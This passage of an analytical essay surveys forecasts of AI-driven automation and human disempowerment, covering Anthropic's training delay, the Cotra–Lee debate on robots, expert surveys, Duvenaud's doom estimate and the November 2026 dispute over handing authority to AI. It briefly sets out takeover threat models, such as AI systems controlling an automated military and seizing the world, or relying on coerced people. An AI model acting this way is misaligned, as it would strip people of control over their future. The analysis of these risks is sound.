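Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, although no incident had forced it to. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Smaller-scale research continued. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into stronger ones.

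In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. The estimate is uncertain because it comes from a model of AI progress, but a small effect is plausible when every other developer keeps going and Anthropic continues its smaller experiments. If all developers stopped for six weeks and none made up the lost time, dangerous capabilities would arrive 42 days later.

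Anthropic's delay is the clearest of the three examples showing that competitors can hold back, because the company chose to accept a disadvantage that its rivals did not. It also shows how little one company's restraint achieves. Amodei has proposed a law under which developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Such a law would remove a careful company's disadvantage, at least among developers in the same country.

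How much a firm loses by waiting also depends on how fast the industry grows. A firm that grows by 20% a year and stops growing for six weeks ends up about 2% smaller than it would have been. In an economy that doubles every year, as in Binder's calculations, the same pause would leave it about 8% smaller. Companies that can hold back in 2026 with little loss might therefore find it harder later, when there would be more reason to do so.

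### How much the lack of displacement proves

Machines in 2026 lack abilities that the argument depends on. Humanoids are usually slower than people, dark factories need human technicians, and no industry can yet maintain and expand itself. Both supporters and critics of the argument should therefore expect most people to still be working now.

The limited displacement seen in 2026 is only weak evidence against the argument, as a made-up calculation shows. Suppose a reader gives the argument a 50% chance of being right. If it is right, the chance of seeing so little displacement in 2026 is perhaps 90%, because the machines aren't capable enough yet. If it is wrong, the chance is perhaps 98%. The reader should then lower the probability only from 50% to about 48%. The fall in jobs for young programmers should likewise raise the probability only a little, because ordinary technologies have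 also displaced particular groups of workers.

Total employment may also fall only late in the shift to AI, as the number of farms with horses did in the shift to tractors. Earlier signs would be how long a factory can run without people, how many hours of human work go into its supplies, and how many of a firm's decisions take effect without anyone's approval. The Census Bureau and McKinsey figures don't measure any of these.

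## Forecasts and expert judgement

Forecasters disagree by decades about when machines could run industry without people, and few have tried to predict what would happen to people afterwards. In their debate, Cotra said she thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee gave it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

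### Why Cotra and Lee disagree

Lee's doubts come partly from one of his own forecasts. Six years before the debate, he saw Starship's delivery robots at George Mason University and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The robots are wheeled boxes that carry lunch at four miles an hour, and Lee doesn't think they needed any major hardware breakthrough. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee suspects that repairs, reliability and thin profit margins held them back.

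He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype humanoid robot with human abilities to 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired machines, and he thinks nobody has that prototype yet. Cotra replied that factories already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids a year. If output doubled every year from the 16,000 that Denain and Rivière counted in 2025, it would reach 100 million a year in just under 13 years, or in a little over six if it doubled every six months. He and Cotra therefore disagree mostly about whether today's robots are good enough to count as the start of that growth.

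Lee's main complaint about robots is their hands. Robots can dance because dancing is mostly physics, but to pick something up without crushing it they must apply exactly the right force. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, mentioned the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers lack the sensors to collect training data on touch. She also gave the usual reply that robots could use different senses from ours, as self-driving cars add lidar and radar to their cameras. Cotra asked whether anybody could build a great robot hand for $100 million. If so, the problem is cost, which tends to fall as production grows. Lee conceded that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned other machines for them, perhaps with bigger knobs.

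Frequent breakdowns can keep robots out of the market without making a self-sufficient fleet impossible. In a hypothetical example, a robot works for 100 hours before its elbow motor fails. If shipping the robot to the factory and fixing it costs $3,000, repairs add $30 to every hour of work, and few firms would buy it. But if another robot could replace the motor in five hours, a fleet would need only about one robot in 21 for repairs, plus the spare parts. Lee made a similar point when he conceded that an AI population that needed only a thousand bodies could tolerate weekly breakdowns.

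The jobs that machines can't finish are scattered, as in Lee's example of the mine in Chile. Somebody has to climb telephone poles and crawl under buildings to connect cables. Lee expects specialised machines to do 95–99% of such work and people to do the rest, with both growing together. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do the rest too. She points out that language models learned to code, write essays and answer history questions at around the same time because developers trained them on a very broad range of material. She thinks robots will learn physical skills in the same way.

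Lee asked why anyone would pay heavily to automate chip factories if the machines would not run much faster without people. Cotra answered that the profit lies in building more factories, since AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can make. Lee agreed that more factories would be profitable but suspected that the real shortage was of Taiwanese experts whose knowledge is hard to write down. If he is right, companies have a strong reason to teach machines that knowledge but will find it difficult.

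Cotra compares robots with self-driving cars, which she thinks were also held back more by their software than by their hardware. Engineers could test this in robots by having people control them remotely. If a skilled operator could do a full day's work with a robot's hands, the hands would be good enough and the software would be the limitation. Lee's doubts about durability would remain, because steel fingers don't heal from damage as human fingers do.

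### The weaker milestone, and what would change their minds

The two disagreed less about a weaker milestone, AI that directs human workers through earpieces. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can replace people at a reasonable cost. His median estimate for such robots is 50 years, so AI might be able to direct people within 40. His doubts about robots are a good reason to expect people to keep their jobs for a long time, but a weaker one to expect them to keep their influence.

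Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems, and she wants researchers to map their jobs and track the number over time. Once that number fell to thousands, she says, an AI could rely on a few people who had been coerced or had willingly joined it.

Cotra and Lee would both watch the number and quality of humanoid robots over the next few years. If general-purpose robotics stagnated, Cotra would expect self-sufficient AI to arrive later, at least if it depended on robots. She would count any automation in the AI supply chain as progress, whereas Lee gives humanoids the most weight. If robotics advanced quickly but companies still bought few humanoids, he would conclude that people were keeping an essential role. The evidence from 2026 is mixed by these standards, since Unitree's prices have fallen sharply but other humanoids have gone back to the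 laboratory for adjustment.

### Cotra's order of events

On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra applies her stages of adequacy, parity and supremacy first to AI research and then to AI production. In April 2026 she expected agents to become barely able to do AI research on their own within a couple of years. She thought parity could follow in another couple of years and supremacy within a year after that, around 2031. At parity, the equivalent of millions of researchers would be working on AI instead of thousands.

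She expects the resulting systems to learn new skills, including how to control robots, mine ore and make semiconductors, from far less data. AI production would then pass through the same three stages as companies built enough robots and installed the AI in enough places. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she said AI would probably beat the best human experts at all remote work in the early 2030s. Within a year or two of that, AI systems might control enough machinery to make more of themselves.

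The second step, physical automation, looks harder than the first. An AI that learns quickly still has to wait for factories, and in Binder's model of the transition, the first doubling of energy production takes four to five years, even under emergency operation. Cotra says she is very uncertain about how hard physical automation will be.

She writes that by the time AI production reached supremacy, every country would rely entirely on an automated military, and AI systems could easily take over the world if they wanted to. Premise 4 would then depend almost entirely on what those systems wanted.

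### Surveys and forecasts of capable AI

Forecasters often use "AGI" to refer to very different AI systems. Cotra told 80,000 Hours about a panel in New York where a moderator defined AGI as AI that can do everything humans can do. About seven of the ten panellists thought such AI was more likely than not to exist by 2030. Eight of the ten then said that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the following ten years. When Cotra questioned some of them, they switched to a weaker definition of AGI.

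The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) avoids some of this confusion with a detailed definition. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) about AI that could outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The AI had to do this on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047. Combining the experts' two medians gives a chance of very roughly 40% by 2050.

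The question is about when most panellists will agree, so the answer includes the time it takes to convince them. Such questions are also easy to misreport. The institute revised *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel, after a critic found an error in its treatment of an earlier question of this kind.

The panel may also be too slow to adjust. It predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would manage, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert about three and a half hours. Before the survey closed, a model had already reached three hours and six minutes.

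The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, expects much faster progress. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, one forecaster moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company with such a system would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software, which is close to what Cotra calls parity. In the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, all the authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed it down. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company.

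The authors also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. This milestone is close enough to the one in the institute's question that different definitions can't explain the whole gap between 2027 and 2050. The institute ran its survey six months earlier, but the two groups also disagree about how fast AI will improve.

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive can change direction quickly. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) shows that forecasters mostly moved their predictions to earlier dates in 2023 and 2024, to later dates in 2025, and to earlier dates again in 2026.

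### Duvenaud's estimate of doom

David Duvenaud forecast a different outcome in his August 2025 interview with Wiblin. He gave a 70–80% chance of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values. As the table shows, these forecasts have little in common.

| Forecaster | Subject | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Machines that can maintain and expand themselves | More likely than not within 10 years |
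| Lee | The same | Less than 10% within 20 years |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI that beats top professionals at non-physical work | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| AI Futures Project's authors | AI that can replace the best AI researchers | Probably in 2027 |
| Duvenaud | Destruction of much of what humanity values | 70–80% by 2100 |

Duvenaud expects life to improve at first as goods and services get cheaper. He thinks the danger comes later, after the machine economy has doubled many times and some basic resource has become scarce. A small group of people living on an acre might then look "criminally decadent", because the same land and energy could support millions of artificial minds that others consider more deserving. This adds a moral argument to premise 5, in which people lose their land because society no longer thinks they should have it.

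He also expects politics to become more hostile. People who live on a fixed public income can mostly gain only at one another's expense, and without jobs they have plenty of time to protest. Governments that restrict protest may then do better than those that allow it.

Duvenaud's historical example is the English aristocracy, which owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution but received little of the new wealth. It is a good warning that owning the existing economy doesn't guarantee a share of later growth. But he believes the aristocrats ended up only a little poorer in absolute terms, which sounds more like a loss of relative power than a catastrophe.

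Duvenaud's 75% estimate of doom seems too high for the argument behind it. If doom required all five premises to be true and they were independent, each would need a probability of about 94%. His definition of doom covers more than starvation, so he may not need all five. However, he told Wiblin that he had no decisive argument against humans living on a small share of the machines' output forever.

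### Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan on slow institutions

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, agree that AI will transform society and keep improving quickly, but they expect people and organisations to set the pace of the transformation. If AI designs new drugs in days, for example, patients will still wait years for clinical trials. They want the trials to change, and ask whether regulators could make testing faster without making it less safe.

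Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI's largest economic effects would take decades. They distinguish inventing a method from building a useful product and from getting people to adopt it. They give the example of a tool from the software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. In the future they describe, people and organisations keep control of AI, and doing so becomes a growing part of most jobs.

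Kapoor and colleagues also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. AI has had more success in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof. Running a company is much more open-ended, so the gap could delay companies in handing top management to AI. The researchers plan to repeat the tests with newer models, which is sensible because such results have gone out of date quickly.

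Competition may weaken the argument that slow organisations will delay the adoption of AI, because customers don't have to wait for an old firm to change. A new software company can use AI agents in every role from its first day and take business from established firms. Hospitals and banks need licences, so their regulators can delay such competition for longer.

Slow delegation can also leave AI systems making most decisions. If people handed over 2% of their remaining decisions every year, after 50 years they would make only about 36% of the decisions they started with. The delay would be valuable if people used it to reform their institutions, which Kapoor and colleagues recommend.

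### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued in public about whether people should hand authority to AI. On 25 November, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees associated with Dario Amodei thought humanity would, and should, safely hand some authority to superintelligent systems. According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, Axios relied on unnamed sources, and Anthropic disputed the account.

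Some of Amodei's rivals had already opposed the idea. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI said it would be "a terrible sales pitch" to offer people a cure for cancer in exchange for all their control over the future. But OpenAI's Dean Ball told Axios that people in AI safety commonly expect a handover, though only some welcome it.

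Dario Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he favoured government by AI. In his statement, which appears in full in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he compares government by AI to autocracy. He argues that people should not give up legitimacy and self-determination for efficiency, even if an autocrat or an AI made better or faster decisions.

He distinguished governing society from doing a particular task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He thinks automating whole tasks is often clearly desirable, but wants caution where AI builds its own successors, checks the safety of other AI or causes serious job losses. He also said his rivals sell much the same products as Anthropic while repeating slogans about human control.

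The Straits Times notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks. In February he told The New York Times that people would want AI to take over life-or-death decisions, and in 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead humans and give them orders. The February remark could fit his distinction, since deciding how to treat a patient is a task. The 2024 prediction is harder to reconcile with it, though he could have expected that outcome without wanting it.

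The distinction is less secure than Amodei suggests. A welfare ministry could let AI assess claims, then forecast spending, then draft new rules. Each is a task, but if nobody at the ministry can evaluate the drafts, the minister who signs them is no longer really governing. Kulveit, Duvenaud and their colleagues fear this kind of gradual change.

Statements of intent are also weak evidence against premise 3, which says that competition makes people delegate more than they would like. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz welcomed the opposition to a handover but argued that strong forces would push towards one after anyone built superintelligence, and that rejecting a handover is not a plan for avoiding it.

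### How good have the forecasts been?

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of AI predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but their predictions were a good guide for anyone who took "in six months" to mean "in six to 18 months".

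Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it scored 94% by September. In a survey from December 2024, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Less than two years later, Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196*.

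Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have a large effect on GDP or employment. Richard Hanania argues in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI were right, and that this makes the lack of disruption more puzzling.

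Cotra's 2020 report on AI timelines correctly expected progress to come from ever more computing power, but put AGI around the 2050s. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, that was about 20 years too late. Lee's article on delivery robots made the opposite mistake, expecting robots on the street too soon. These errors give Cotra a reason to distrust caution like Lee's, and Lee a reason to distrust optimism like Cotra's. Todd's review covers mostly software, so it favours Cotra's view of the software that controls robots but is little help with hardware such as elbow motors.

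Forecasts about jobs can fail even when the predicted technology arrives. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of modern AI, predicted in 2016 that computers would make radiologists unnecessary within about five years. AI now reads many scans, but radiologists still have jobs. In an interview quoted in Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), Hinton explained that cheaper readings led hospitals to do more scans, and that radiologists do much more than read them. He had based his view of the profession on a former student who disliked people and only interpreted scans.

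Institutions are even harder to forecast. Test scores arrive every few months and often follow a trend, so forecasters can find and correct their mistakes, as Todd did. No democracy has ever lost its need for human workers, and there may be no second attempt to learn from. Unlike test scores, institutions can also change because voters dislike a forecast. A warning that citizens will lose their income might persuade them to vote for a public fund, which would make the warning false.

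A good record on capabilities should therefore raise confidence mainly in premise 1, and perhaps in premise 2. Suppose a reader gives premise 1 a 60% chance of being true, and the other four a 30% chance of all being true if premise 1 is. The chance that all five are true is then 18%. If the reader raises premise 1 to 95% after reading Todd's review, the total rises only to about 29%. To go above 30%, the reader would need evidence about the other premises, including whether owners, courts and voters can keep control.
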